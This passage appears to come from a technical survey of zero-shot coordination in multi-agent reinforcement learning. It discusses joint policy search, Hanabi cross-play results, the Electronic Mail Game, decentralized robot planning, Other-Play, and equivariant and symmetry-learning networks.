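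To simplify the engineering, the program in these experiments ran the search once and gave every player the result, rather than having each player run it. The scores therefore show how well a shared solution performs, but they don't test whether separate machines could reproduce 10,000 training updates exactly. If the machines could not, two players might end up with different conventions.

RL search is also not guaranteed to find the best joint deviation. It starts from the blueprint, and Fickinger and colleagues warn that it may get stuck in a poor solution if the blueprint is weak. In Cat and Dog, for example, Bob would gain by guessing only if Alice's random experiments with the light happened to match the animal often enough.

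### Joint policy search in bridge

Tian, Gong and Jiang (2020), in *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information*, found a way to calculate the value of a joint change without re-evaluating the whole game. If $\pi_b$ is the old joint policy and $\pi'$ the new one, each possible record of the game $\tau$ at which agent $i$ acts contributes

$$\rho(\tau) = P(\tau \mid \pi')\left[\sum_a \pi'(a \mid \tau^i)\, Q_{\pi_b}(\tau, a) - V_{\pi_b}(\tau)\right].$$

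Here $V_{\pi_b}(\tau)$ is the expected return from $\tau$ under the old policy. The contributions add up exactly to $J(\pi') - J(\pi_b)$ and are zero wherever the policy stays the same.

In Cat and Dog, suppose the pair switches from the blueprint above to "lit means cat, dark means dog". Alice's change lowers the value from 5 to 0.5 under Bob's old policy, so it contributes −4.5. Bob's change then raises the value from 0.5 to 10, so it contributes +9.5. The total of +5 takes the return from 5 to 10. Bob's contribution counts only because the formula uses the probability of reaching each situation under the *new* policy. Under the old policy, he never sees a light without also seeing the animal.

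Joint policy search uses this formula to test sequences of changes by successive players. In games small enough that every state can be listed, it never makes the policy worse. In one such game, the first player sends seven binary signals to identify one of 128 numbers. A standard method that improves one player at a time succeeded 85% of the time, and adding joint policy search raised this to 100%. In harder games, the search still did not reach the best known solutions.

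Tian and colleagues then applied a sample-based version to bidding in bridge, where two partners describe their hands to each other through bids while competing against another pair. The search ran during training, in a small share of the practice games, and the trained program could play without it. The search considered changes to one player's bid and the partner's next bid together. Against ten independently trained programs, the trained policy won by 0.66 International Match Points (IMPs) per deal. A policy trained further without search won by 0.27, and one trained with search over only one player's bids won by 0.37.

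The program also beat WBridge5, a former computer world champion, by 0.63 IMPs per deal over 1,000 deals, with a standard error of 0.22. For comparison, a top professional team beats an advanced amateur team by about 1.5 IMPs per deal. But the test replaced the play of the cards with a calculation that assumes everyone can see all four hands. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this puts WBridge5 at a disadvantage, because its designers optimised it for real play.

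### Deviations that explain themselves

Some joint deviations are easier to coordinate because one agent's deviation makes sense only if the other responds in a particular way. In *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination*, Hu, Sokota and colleagues (2022) describe a game in which Alice stands on a balcony and Bob stands below, next to a lever that releases either a trampoline or a tiger. Alice can see which, but Bob sees only whether she jumps. If the blueprint is for Alice to stay and Bob not to use the lever, neither can gain by deviating alone. But if Alice jumps, Bob can infer that the lever releases a trampoline, because she would have had no reason to jump if it released a tiger.

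Their method, IMPROVISED, looks for an action $a_1$ that Alice would never take under the blueprint and a response $a_2$ that does not depend on Bob's private information. In its simplest form, both players calculate

$$(a_1^*, a_2^*) = \arg\max_{a_1, a_2}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau^1 \sim B^G}\left[\max\left(Q(\tau^1, a_1, a_2),\; V_{\pi_b}(\tau^1)\right)\right],$$

where $\tau^1$ is Alice's history, drawn from the public belief. The inner maximum reflects that Alice will deviate only when what she sees makes it worthwhile. She and Bob can each do this calculation alone, provided that there are no ties.

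IMPROVISED found the best policy in the balcony game every time. MAPPO found it in two of 20 training runs and QMIX in none of 24. Hu and colleagues also tested IMPROVISED on the finesse in three-player Hanabi, with a blueprint that imitates human players. They chose 200 situations in which a finesse would work if the first two players attempted it. The blueprint alone attempted it in none of them, SPARTA in 15, and two versions of IMPROVISED in 51 and 62. The version that attempted 62 ranks Bob's responses by how likely they are to improve on the blueprint, and the other ranks them by expected return. Over 100 complete games, the second version raised the blueprint's average score from 17.8 to 23.54.

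The method does not help in Cat and Dog, where the light could carry information but nothing in the game determines which meaning Bob should give it. In the formula, lighting the bulb and having Bob respond "cat" has a value of 7.5, because Alice would light the bulb for a cat and remove the wall for a dog. The response "dog" has the same value, as do both responses to a dark bulb. To deal with such ties, Hu and colleagues have Alice assume that Bob chooses at random, with better responses more likely. He is then equally likely to guess either animal, so using the light is worth at most 0.5, and she removes the wall.

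### Small changes instead of range-search

Range-search is necessary because a partner's search may have changed its policy by any amount. In their work on update equivalence, Sokota and colleagues keep each change small instead. Every agent searches only from its own history, treats its partners' past actions as if they came from the blueprint, and multiplies the blueprint's probability of each action $a$ by $e^{\eta \hat{Q}(a)}$, as described earlier for one searcher. The resulting beliefs are slightly wrong, but the step size $\eta$ limits how far the partners' actual policies can move from the blueprint.

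Sokota and colleagues prove that all agents can make this update at once without lowering the expected return if the blueprint gives every action some probability, the action values are exact, and $\eta$ is small enough. The agents no longer need a common random seed, because none of them has to reproduce another's search. The method can still stop at a local optimum. In Cat and Dog, if Bob nearly always passes when he sees a light and splits his rare guesses equally between cat and dog, small updates will not lead Alice away from removing the wall.

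In standard two-player Hanabi, this method raised a blueprint's score from 24.24 to 24.62. It took about two seconds per move, compared with 180 for RL search. In the version with seven cards per hand and four hint tokens, where range-search is impossible, it scored 24.28 and RL search scored 24.18. Small step sizes missed improvements in that version, while overly large ones made the beliefs so inaccurate that search could make play worse.

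Ataraxos, the newer program by Sokota and colleagues, uses a similar update and can also run it for all players.

| Players | Average score when all search | Perfect games when all search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.65 | 78% |
| 3 | 24.86 | 90% |
| 4 | 24.85 | 88% |
| 5 | 24.41 | 58% |

The average score rises with each additional player who searches, and the gains are especially large in games with more players.

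## What goes wrong when the agreement is missing

Search during play works because each agent knows, at least approximately, how its partners choose their actions. Without that knowledge, an agent may misread a partner that has departed from their shared policy. Two agents may also have learned conflicting conventions, or a partner's unusual move may lead to a situation the agent never saw in training. These failures need different remedies, although in a long game one often leads to another.

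### Wrong beliefs

In the earlier example with three possible hands, the blueprint tells the observer's partner to take action A if the observer holds hand x or z, and B if it holds y. Suppose the hand is y, and the partner runs its own search, finds that A is slightly better and takes it. The observer doesn't know about the search, so it rules out y and raises the probability of x to 2/3. It plays the card, expecting to gain 1/3, but loses 1, whereas discarding would have earned 0.2.

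The error also persists, because Bayes' rule multiplies each hand's old probability by the likelihood of the new evidence, and a probability of zero stays at zero. If a later hint rules out x and z, the observer has no possible hands left and cannot calculate a belief.

Lerer and colleagues ran into this problem when they let both players search independently in two-player Hanabi, each assuming that the other followed the SmartBot blueprint. They had each player allow for some uncertainty about its partner's policy to keep the beliefs from becoming empty. In the three-hand example, an observer that gives its partner a 5% chance of choosing the other action would still give hand y a probability of about 1.7% after seeing action A, so later evidence could raise it again. Lerer and colleagues also varied the threshold for departing from the blueprint.

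| Threshold | Score with uncertainty 0.05 | Score with uncertainty 0.1 | Score with uncertainty 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.41 | 14.22 | 13.69 |
| 0.1 | 23.62 | 23.48 | 22.41 |
| 0.2 | 24.18 | 24.12 | 23.57 |
| 0.5 | 24.02 | 24.01 | 23.83 |

SmartBot scores 22.99 without search and 24.21 with one searcher. Two independent searchers with no threshold score more than eight points lower than two players who don't search, even though both know the blueprint. The best result for two independent searchers, 24.18, is slightly below the score with one searcher.

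The threshold helps because the rollouts omit some of the harm a deviation does. In the rollouts, the partner follows the blueprint after a deviation, but in the actual game it searches again, from a false belief. The estimates are also noisy, so without a threshold a player often deviates for a gain that is tiny or does not exist, and misleads its partner each time. A threshold restricts deviations to cases where the gain probably outweighs the omitted harm. If it is too high, the players pass up improvements, which may be why a threshold of 0.5 did worse than 0.2 at the two lower levels of uncertainty. More uncertainty about the partner lowered the score at every threshold, presumably because the players then learned less from the moves that did follow the blueprint.

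### Incompatible conventions

A threshold cannot help agents that never shared a blueprint, because they may misread even their partners' most ordinary signals. In Cat and Dog, if two teams that have learned opposite light codes exchange players, the mixed pairs score −10. If training runs settle on each code equally often, a random pair shares a code half the time and averages 0. The players would do better to remove the wall, which scores 5, or even to end the game at once, which scores 1.

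A majority for one code helps less than one might expect. If a share $f$ of the runs learns one code and the rest learn the other, two random runs match with probability $m = f^2 + (1-f)^2$, and their average return is

$$10m - 10(1-m) = 20m - 10 = 10(2f-1)^2.$$

Signalling averages more than the 5 earned by removing the wall only if $m$ exceeds 3/4, which requires more than 85% of the runs to learn the same code. If 70% do, signalling averages 1.6.

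The damage depends on the penalty for misreading a signal. Suppose two teams playing Trade Comm, the game with 12 items and 12 words, each assign words to items separately and arbitrarily. A pair with one player from each team would complete the trade about once in 144 games, as often as a pair that doesn't communicate. In Cat and Dog, a misread signal is worse than no signal, because a wrong guess loses 10 and Bob could have passed instead.

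The best-known measurement in Hanabi comes from Hu and colleagues' 2020 work on learning rules. They trained 12 agents with SAD, using four versions of the network and three random seeds for each, and tested every pairing on 10,000 games. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one badly matched pair, an agent hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second card.

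This gap may reflect the details of the experiment as well as self-play itself. When Hu and colleagues gave SAD the extra task of predicting whether cards were playable or safe to discard, cross-play rose to 17.65, while self-play barely changed, at 24.09. They suggest that the task encourages agents to rely on grounded information. Much of the remaining loss came from a single agent, and without it the cross-play average was 21.09. Removing the worst of the plain SAD agents raised their average only to 3.02, so poor cross-play was widespread in that group. Another self-play agent scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random seeds, though Hu and colleagues had picked this agent for its good cross-play.

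Agents trained by the same method can still cooperate badly if their seeds differ. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, trained ten agents with each of three methods, changing only the seed. In cross-play within each method, SAD averaged 14.12, independent Q-learning 13.55 and VDN 7.70. The gap between self-play and cross-play varies widely, and self-play scores are a poor guide to its size. Self-play scores of 23.97 and 24.09 are almost the same, but the corresponding cross-play scores differ by 15 points. Some of these clashes come from arbitrary labels, such as colour names, which a suitable learning rule can ignore.

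Yu and colleagues also paired all 30 of their agents with one another and recorded how often each new partner did what the agent's training partner would have done in the same situation. Scores rose almost linearly with this similarity, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91 for the three methods. However, the 900 pairings include each agent with itself, where the similarity is complete and the score is high. The measure counts any difference in behaviour, so it cannot show whether a low score came from a misread signal or from an agent not knowing how to respond.

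### Unfamiliar situations

An agent can fail even when it interprets its partner correctly. Suppose a cautious Alice, who always removes the wall, plays with a Bob who trained with a partner that used the light. Bob can now see the cat, so his belief is correct without any convention. But he may never have learned what to do when his partner removes the wall. Of the nine optimal joint policies for each light code, only one has him name both animals correctly when he sees them. All nine earn 10 with his training partner, so self-play does not favor that one. If he picks among his three options at random, the pair earns −4.83 on average instead of 5.

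Agents controlled by neural networks have this problem on a larger scale. A network produces an action for any history, but training corrects its choices only in histories that the agent and its partners reach. When a new partner makes an odd move, the agent has to extrapolate. Its reply may be unfamiliar to the partner, and both can soon be far from any history they reached in training.

More varied practice seems to help. Yu and colleagues trained agents by ordinary self-play for 400 rounds, then replaced 20% of the partner's actions with random legal ones for another 100. Compared with 500 rounds of ordinary training, this raised the average cross-play score from 7.70 to 11.38 for VDN and from 13.55 to 15.72 for independent Q-learning. SAD's increase, from 14.12 to 14.70, was smaller than the statistical error. Random replacements worked better than using the partner's best or worst alternative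 action.

These gains may have come from the agents learning to handle more situations, or from their depending less on conventions, since random moves make signals less reliable. Yu and colleagues offer an explanation like the second, but the experiment does not separate the two effects.

### Almost common knowledge

Agents that reason in the same way can also fail to coordinate if some fact about their situation is not quite common knowledge. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that a long chain of "I know that you know that I know" may not be an adequate substitute for common knowledge.

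Two players, Alice and Bob, each choose A or B. In the ordinary state, A is best for each player whatever the other does. In the special state, both do well if they both choose B, but a player who chooses B alone takes a loss. Only Alice learns which state has occurred. In the special state, her computer automatically sends Bob's computer a message. His computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message fails to arrive with a small probability $\varepsilon$, so the exchange eventually stops. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent.

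The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives the ordinary state a probability of 0.51 and the special state 0.49. For illustration, suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, choosing B together in the special state gives each player a payoff of 2, choosing B alone gives a payoff of −4, and choosing A never gives a negative payoff. The argument then proceeds one message at a time.

1. If Alice's computer has sent nothing, the state is ordinary and she chooses A.
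2. If Bob's computer has sent nothing, he received no message. Either the state is ordinary, or it is special and Alice's message went missing. The probability that it is ordinary is $0.51 / (0.51 + 0.49\varepsilon)$, or about 0.91. Alice chooses A in that case, so Bob would probably be alone in choosing B. He chooses A.
3. If Alice's computer has sent one message and received no reply, she knows that the state is special. Either her message failed, with probability $\varepsilon$, or it arrived and Bob's confirmation failed, with probability $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon$. Her message is therefore the one that failed with probability $1/(2-\varepsilon)$, or about 0.53. Bob then chooses A, so B would earn her at most $0.47 \times 2 - 0.53 \times 4$, or about −1.2. She chooses A.
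4. The same calculation applies at every later step. A player whose last message got no answer always finds it slightly more likely that the message failed than that the answer did, and the previous step shows that the partner then chooses A.

So both players choose A after any number of messages, even though in the special state both may know that B would be better, know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels. With common knowledge of the state, they could choose B. According to *Faulty Communication*, a later study of variations on the game, the result still holds with more realistic timing and can extend to more than two players. But it requires players to follow the argument through every step, and those who stop after a few steps may choose B after a long exchange.

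Fewer confirmations would help these players, but more would not. Suppose Bob's computer never replies, and he plans to choose B if Alice's message arrives. Alice cannot tell whether it did, so she expects $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 4 = 1.4$ from choosing B and does so. Confirmations hurt because when one is missing, she doubts that her message arrived.

The game is also harsher than the problem that a cooperative team faces, because it penalises only the player who chooses B alone. Suppose instead that both players gain 2 when they make the right choice together, both lose 4 when their choices differ, and both get 0 if they choose A in the special state. They can agree that Alice will choose B in the special state and that Bob will choose B if any message arrives. This fails only when the first message is lost, which happens in 4.9% of games. The players earn 1.71 on average, compared with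 1.02 if they always choose A. Neither player can gain by changing the agreed policy alone, even if no confirmation arrives.

But always choosing A is also stable, because a player who switches to B alone causes a mismatch, so the players can only reach the better policy by changing together. Agents without an agreed policy may therefore be unable to use messages that nearly always arrive, even though a team with one can cope with unreliable messages.

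### Plans made from different observations

Robots face this problem in practice when they cannot share everything they see. In *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing*, Kundu, Rafaeli Shimron and colleagues (2024) studied two robots that plan together from different observations. Each robot calculates the best joint action under its own belief, then carries out its own part. If they choose different joint actions, the combination they carry out may be bad under both beliefs, and the robots might even collide.

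The simulated robots searched a grid for disaster victims. They knew each other's positions and actions, but each had its own observations, which were wrong 25% of the time. Without communication, they selected different joint actions on 87% to 90% of steps. Such a mismatch does not always cause harm, but it means at least one robot is wrong about what the other will do.

Sharing every observation removed the mismatches but required 400 messages over 200 steps. Kundu and colleagues reduced this number by having each robot check whether a message is necessary.

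1. The robot finds the best joint action given its own observations.
2. It works out which joint action its partner would choose for every set of observations the partner might have made.
3. It does the same for every set of observations that, as far as the partner knows, it might have made itself.

If no possible observation would change the robots' choice, that choice is common knowledge even though their beliefs still differ, so they can act without sending a message. Otherwise, they send observations until the check succeeds. This eliminated the mismatches with about 60% of the messages. A relaxed version, which accepts a sufficiently probable match, needed as little as 42% and left mismatches on at most about 1% of steps.

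The check takes more computation and still depends on working communication. When communication was unavailable on 30 of the 200 steps, the robots using the full check chose different joint actions on about 8% of all steps. Even robots that tried to share everything chose different joint actions on 10.5% of steps.

Agents can also agree on an action that is wrong given their combined knowledge. Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman (2025), in *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs*, give an example with two agents looking for fires. Each has privately observed that the cell to the right seems empty, and they have to decide which cell to inspect next. Suppose the right-hand cell was equally likely to be empty or on fire before they looked, and each observation is right 75% of the time. Each agent is then 75% sure that the cell is empty.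 If both are 80% sure about the cell below, both prefer to go right, where they are less certain. But if they combined their observations, they would be 90% sure about the right-hand cell, so they should both go down.

Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman therefore have each agent consider what its partner might have seen and look for the joint action most likely to be best given all the observations. If no action is likely enough to be best, the agents communicate. In the small fire test, this method found the same action as a planner with all the data. The average return, judged with all the data, improved from −1.37 to −1.31, a small difference compared with the variation between runs.

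Delays make the problem worse because agents may act on information from different times. *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (2026) proposes adding an estimator to already trained agents so that each can estimate the current state when messages are late or missing. This can bring an agent's information up to date, but two agents may still arrive at different estimates.

An agent's visible action can sometimes confirm that it received a message. *On the Optimality of Implicit Feedback in Markov Decision Processes* (Planchon, Chiariotti and colleagues, 2026) studies a transmitter that sees the state of a process and sends updates to a receiver, which controls the process. Updates can get lost, and the receiver cannot tell a lost update from a decision not to send one. But the transmitter sees the receiver's actions. If the receiver's policy prescribes different actions depending on whether an update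 arrived, the transmitter can tell whether it did without a reply. Planchon and colleagues call such joint policies "revealing" and prove conditions under which they are optimal. In simulations, these policies were optimal under a much wider range of conditions than the proofs cover.

With a revealing policy, the receiver may have to avoid the most useful action to keep the two cases distinct. Such policies also depend on prior agreement, because the transmitter can read the action as a confirmation only if it knows the receiver's policy.

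### Different descriptions of the game

In zero-shot coordination, agents have no prior agreement on a policy, but the rules of the game are normally common knowledge. Designers who train their agents separately in simulation therefore need identical simulators. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) relaxes this assumption. The true game $E$ is drawn from a known distribution, and each agent $i$ receives its own inaccurate description $E^i$. The agents know how such errors arise, but not which errors are in their own description or their partner's.

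Anwar and colleagues show that this is equivalent to ordinary zero-shot coordination in a larger game. Its states $(s, E)$ include the true game $E$, which is hidden from the agents, and each agent $i$ privately observes $E^i$. The rules of the larger game are common knowledge, so designers can apply existing methods to it. The agents must therefore still share some knowledge in advance, namely a distribution over games and a model of the errors. In one test, agents still coordinated well when they had only a rough estimate of how inaccurate their partner's description was.

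The main experiments used a three-lever game. Two players earn a lever's reward if they both pull it and lose 2 otherwise, and each sees the rewards with random errors. In a 16-round version, the players also see each other's previous choice. Agents trained by ordinary self-play did well with their training partners but generally badly with others. Agents trained with errors of one fixed size did better, but when one player had accurate information and the other did not, the pair performed as though both were badly informed.

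Training with many different sizes of error fixed this in the repeated game. A player with exact information paired with a very poorly informed one then did about as well as two players with exact information, because the less informed player could learn from its partner's choices. The training made little difference in the one-round version because the players had no chance to exchange information.

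This broader training also helped little when only one of the two players had it. A player who knows which lever is best cannot communicate this by pulling it unless the partner has learned to follow. It is also not enough for both players to be willing to follow. If each copies the lever the other pulled in the previous round, they swap levers every time and never match.

### Messages need a convention too

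Communication during play can make up for missing observations when the agents already agree on what the messages mean. Kundu and colleagues' two robots send observations in a shared format, have each other's sensor models, and break ties by the same rule, so their plans will always agree after enough messages. Alice's light in Cat and Dog is a perfectly reliable channel but useless to a pair with opposite codes. If the pair also had a shared language, one sentence about what the light means would be enough.

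Without a shared language, the players could learn from the result if they played again. A score of −10 after a guess in the dark shows that their codes are opposite. But if both switch codes, they will still be opposite in the next game. Exactly one of them must switch, so they need another rule, such as "the second player adapts". If each switches with probability one half, they have an even chance of matching in each new game and need two more games on average to match.

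Zero-shot coordination allows no such practice games. Players have time to notice a misunderstanding within a single game of Hanabi, but each hint uses up a token, and a misread hint can lose the team a life before either player knows that anything is wrong.

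## Agreeing on a learning rule that ignores arbitrary labels

When designers can agree only on a learning rule, the rule has to steer separately trained agents away from conventions that a stranger could not guess. Many such conventions depend on arbitrary labels. In Hanabi, for example, red is no better than blue as a signal for "play your newest card", so one self-play run may settle on red and the next on blue. Other-Play, the learning rule that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains each agent with a partner that may have settled on the other color. Conventions that depend on the labels then fail during training, so the agents learn not to rely on them.

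### Symmetries of a game

Other-Play needs to know which labels are arbitrary. A symmetry of a Dec-POMDP is a relabelling $\phi$ of the states, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged. It swaps names one for one, so that for all states and actions

$$P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = P(s' \mid s, a), \qquad R(\phi(s), \phi(a)) = R(s, a),$$

and the same holds for the probabilities of the observations and of the first state. For example, if a robot has to reach the centre of a square room, the mirror image of the room is the same problem, provided that "left" and "right" also trade places among the robot's moves. In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable, which gives $5! = 120$ symmetries. The ranks are not, because each stack has to run from 1 to 5.

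Cat and Dog has two basic symmetries. One swaps the light's on and off states, and the other swaps cat and dog, including in Bob's guesses. Either swap alone reverses a light code, but applying both leaves it unchanged.

A relabelled policy $\phi(\pi)$ does the same things as $\pi$ under different names:

$$\phi(\pi)(\phi(a) \mid \phi(\tau)) = \pi(a \mid \tau).$$

Self-play maximises $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-Play instead maximises the expected return with a randomly relabelled partner,

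$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of all symmetries and each is equally likely. In Cat and Dog, half the relabellings preserve a light code and half reverse it, so each code is worth $\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times (-10) = 0$. Removing the wall and naming the visible animal is worth 5 under every relabelling, and no other policy does better.

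### The lever game

The objective also explains the choice of the tenth lever in the earlier lever game, where two players must pull the same lever. Nine levers give a reward of 1.0, and the tenth gives 0.9. The nine levers are symmetric, so if a policy picks one of them, a randomly relabelled partner pulls the same one with probability 1/9, and the expected reward is only 0.11. Relabelling cannot move the tenth lever, because no other lever gives 0.9, so a policy that pulls it receives the full 0.9.

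If all ten levers gave a reward of 1.0, no rule that ignores labels could earn more than 0.1 on average. Cutting one lever's reward to 0.9 lets strangers tell it apart and both choose it, which raises their expected reward to 0.9. Hu and colleagues trained agents on this game with 30 random seeds. The Other-Play agents earned 0.9 with both their training partners and strangers, while the self-play agents earned 1.0 in training and mostly failed with strangers.

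### How training works

A designer can apply Other-Play on top of almost any self-play method:

1. At the start of each practice game, the program draws a random symmetry for each agent separately.
2. Each agent sees the game through its own relabelling. In Hanabi, a card that is red to one agent may be blue to the other.
3. When an agent acts, the program translates the action back to the original labels and carries it out.
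4. The learning method updates the policies as usual.

Applying the same relabelling to the whole team doesn't change its expected return, so drawing a symmetry for each agent gives the same expected return as drawing one for the partner alone. In this training, an agent can still point out all of its partner's red cards, and the partner still learns which cards share a colour. But the partner may see those cards as blue, so a convention such as "red means play your newest card" no longer works.

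### Is it the best rule to share?

Hu and colleagues argued that two designers could not agree on a better learning rule than Other-Play. They treated the choice of rule as a game between the designers, in which a "meta-equilibrium" is a pair of rules such that neither designer gains by changing rules alone. If the game the agents play has no labels, a learning rule cannot prefer a policy to its relabelled versions, so it must produce all of them equally often. The expected return of two separately trained agents is then the Other-Play value of the policy. Other-Play maximises this value, so the best possible meta-equilibrium would be for both designers to use it.

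The argument assumes that the best policy under the objective is unique apart from relabelling. Treutlein and colleagues found a game where this is false. Two players each pull one of two levers, twice. They gain 1 each time they match and lose 1 each time they don't, and before the second pull each sees what the other did. Without labels to distinguish the levers, both choose at random in the first round, for an average score of 0. If they happen to match, they can use that to coordinate the second pull, either by both repeating their lever or by both switching to the other one.

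If both players follow the same plan, a match in the first round guarantees a match in the second. If they miss in the first round, they choose at random again. Each plan is therefore worth $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = 0.5$, the highest Other-Play value when the players are also interchangeable. But if one player repeats and the other switches, a match in the first round guarantees a miss in the second, and the pair averages −0.5. If training runs learn each plan equally often, random pairs average 0. No relabelling of the levers turns "repeat" into "switch", so Other-Play never exposes an agent to the other plan.

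A third lever would remove the problem. If both players pull the same lever, they should pull it again, because they cannot single out one of the other two. If they pull different levers, they should both switch to the one that neither has pulled.

Treutlein and colleagues defined the label-free coordination problem to compare learning rules exactly. Each designer receives a copy of the same game with its own random labels and applies the learning rule to that copy. The test translates the resulting policies back to the original game, takes one player from each designer and measures the return. A rule is optimal if no other rule achieves a higher return when all designers use the same rule. Other-Play is not always optimal, because it may return "repeat" in one run and "switch" in another.

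One remedy is for each designer to train several policies with Other-Play and keep the one that scores highest under a neural network with random weights, which all designers generate from the same seed. Each designer removes the labels from the game records, for example by numbering the levers in order of appearance, and the network turns each record into a number. A policy's score is the average of these numbers over many games. With this tie-breaking step, Other-Play is provably optimal for the label-free problem. In experiments with up to 32 candidate policies per designer, separately trained agents came close to the best possible score.

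Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless rejected their own solution. A shared random network is an arbitrary agreement made in advance, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid. They concluded that the formal problem was the wrong target. A general preference for simple policies might justify "repeat" over "switch", but there is no natural way to break some ties. In another of their games, one player has an extra task in the last round, which makes the two players distinguishable. After a miss, the best policies under Other-Play have one particular player change levers. Strangers could reasonably disagree about which player that should be, and if both change, they miss again. Choosing at random would be more sensible for both, but that policy scores lower on the formal objective, so no method of breaking ties between optimal policies would select it.

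### Other-Play in Hanabi

For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD agents by randomly permuting the colours. The table compares the resulting agents with the SAD agents from the earlier cross-play test. Each row again covers 12 agents across four network designs.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
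| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-Play raised cross-play scores by almost 13 points while barely lowering self-play scores. The prediction task alone did slightly better, and combining the two worked best. The benefit of Other-Play also depended on the network. Agents with the simplest design cooperated almost perfectly with each other, while those with larger networks developed different strategies.

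SAD with Other-Play still scores more than eight points lower in cross-play than in self-play. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this gap may come from incompatible optimal policies, in which case better training would not close it. At least one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Permuting the colours leaves this convention unchanged, so it breaks no symmetry, but a new partner has no way to guess it.

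### A test with 20 people

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, without being told anything about either. Half the participants played with the Other-Play agent first. The experimenters gave each deck to two different people, one playing with each agent, so that lucky cards would not favour either agent.

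| | Other-Play agent | Self-play agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with people | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Standard error | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| Games that ended with the third lost life | 45% | 85% |

The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three. If the agents were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 250 tests.

The test was small, and each person played only one game with each program. The scores also use the lenient count, and under the published rules almost half of the Other-Play agent's games would score zero. The test used one agent for each method, picked for its good cross-play. The Other-Play agent had also trained on the prediction task, and the self-play agent came from an earlier study, so the test does not isolate the effect of Other-Play. In a separate experiment, an older program, hand-written to play with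 people, had averaged about 15 points.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a Hanabi experiment with 241 people, in which a team's final score only weakly predicted how participants felt about their artificial partner. The researchers included an Other-Play agent because previous work had found that it scored well with other programs but got poor ratings from people. In their own tests among programs, it averaged 16.4 points with a mixed pool of partners, the highest average of the eight agents they later paired with people.

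### Building the symmetry into the network

Other-Play encourages an agent to treat symmetric situations alike, but the network still has to learn this from examples. In *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022) build the symmetry into the network instead. A policy is equivariant if relabelling its observations relabels its actions in the same way. For example, a policy that hints red in one situation would hint blue if red and blue were swapped throughout that situation.

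Any network $\psi$ can be converted into an equivariant one by averaging:

$$S(\psi)(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} g^{-1}\,\psi(g\,x).$$

The program relabels the input $x$ in every way in the set $G$, runs the network on each version, translates the answers back and averages them. If $G$ is a group, meaning that combining or undoing its relabellings always gives a relabelling in $G$, then relabelling the input beforehand only changes the order of the terms in the sum. Using all 120 colour permutations would be slow, so the experiments used groups of five or ten.

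Designers can apply the conversion to finished agents without further training. With the group of ten, it raised the cross-play score of the SAD agents from 2.52 to 3.61, of independent Q-learning agents from 10.53 to 13.62, and of the Other-Play agents from 15.32 to 16.48. The Other-Play agents' gain shows that Other-Play had not made them fully equivariant, since averaging would have left an equivariant network unchanged.

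An equivariant agent can still be a poor partner. An agent that picks its actions uniformly at random is equivariant, and averaging a policy over relabellings can push it towards random play if the policy behaves very differently under each one. Muglich and colleagues suggest this is a likely reason the larger group didn't always help the SAD agents, whose conventions are very specialised.

### Learning which policies are interchangeable

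Other-Play and equivariant networks require someone to supply the symmetries. They also protect only against differences in labels, but two equally good conventions may differ in other ways. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the symmetries of the game with a larger set. An expected return symmetry is a relabelling of actions and observations that turns every optimal self-play policy into another optimal one. The definition considers only policies that give every action some probability, with better actions more likely, so it also covers situations that perfect play would never reach.

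Suppose two players get the same total reward whether both choose 0 or both choose 1, but the reward arrives immediately for 0 and one step later for 1. Swapping 0 and 1 changes the rules, so it is not a symmetry of the game. But it exchanges two equally good conventions, and two strangers could easily pick different ones.

Designers can learn these relabellings without knowing the rules of the game. In the Hanabi experiment, each agent did so on its own.

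1. It trained six self-play policies from different seeds.
2. It chose 64 random swaps of two actions. For each, it trained a network to relabel the observations so that the transformed policies would still score well.
3. It kept the 11 relabellings that best preserved the score and used them in Other-Play.

All three groups of five agents below used independent PPO (IPPO), the policy-gradient method described earlier, as their basic learning method.

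| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| IPPO with Other-Play, all 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| IPPO with Other-Play, 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 |

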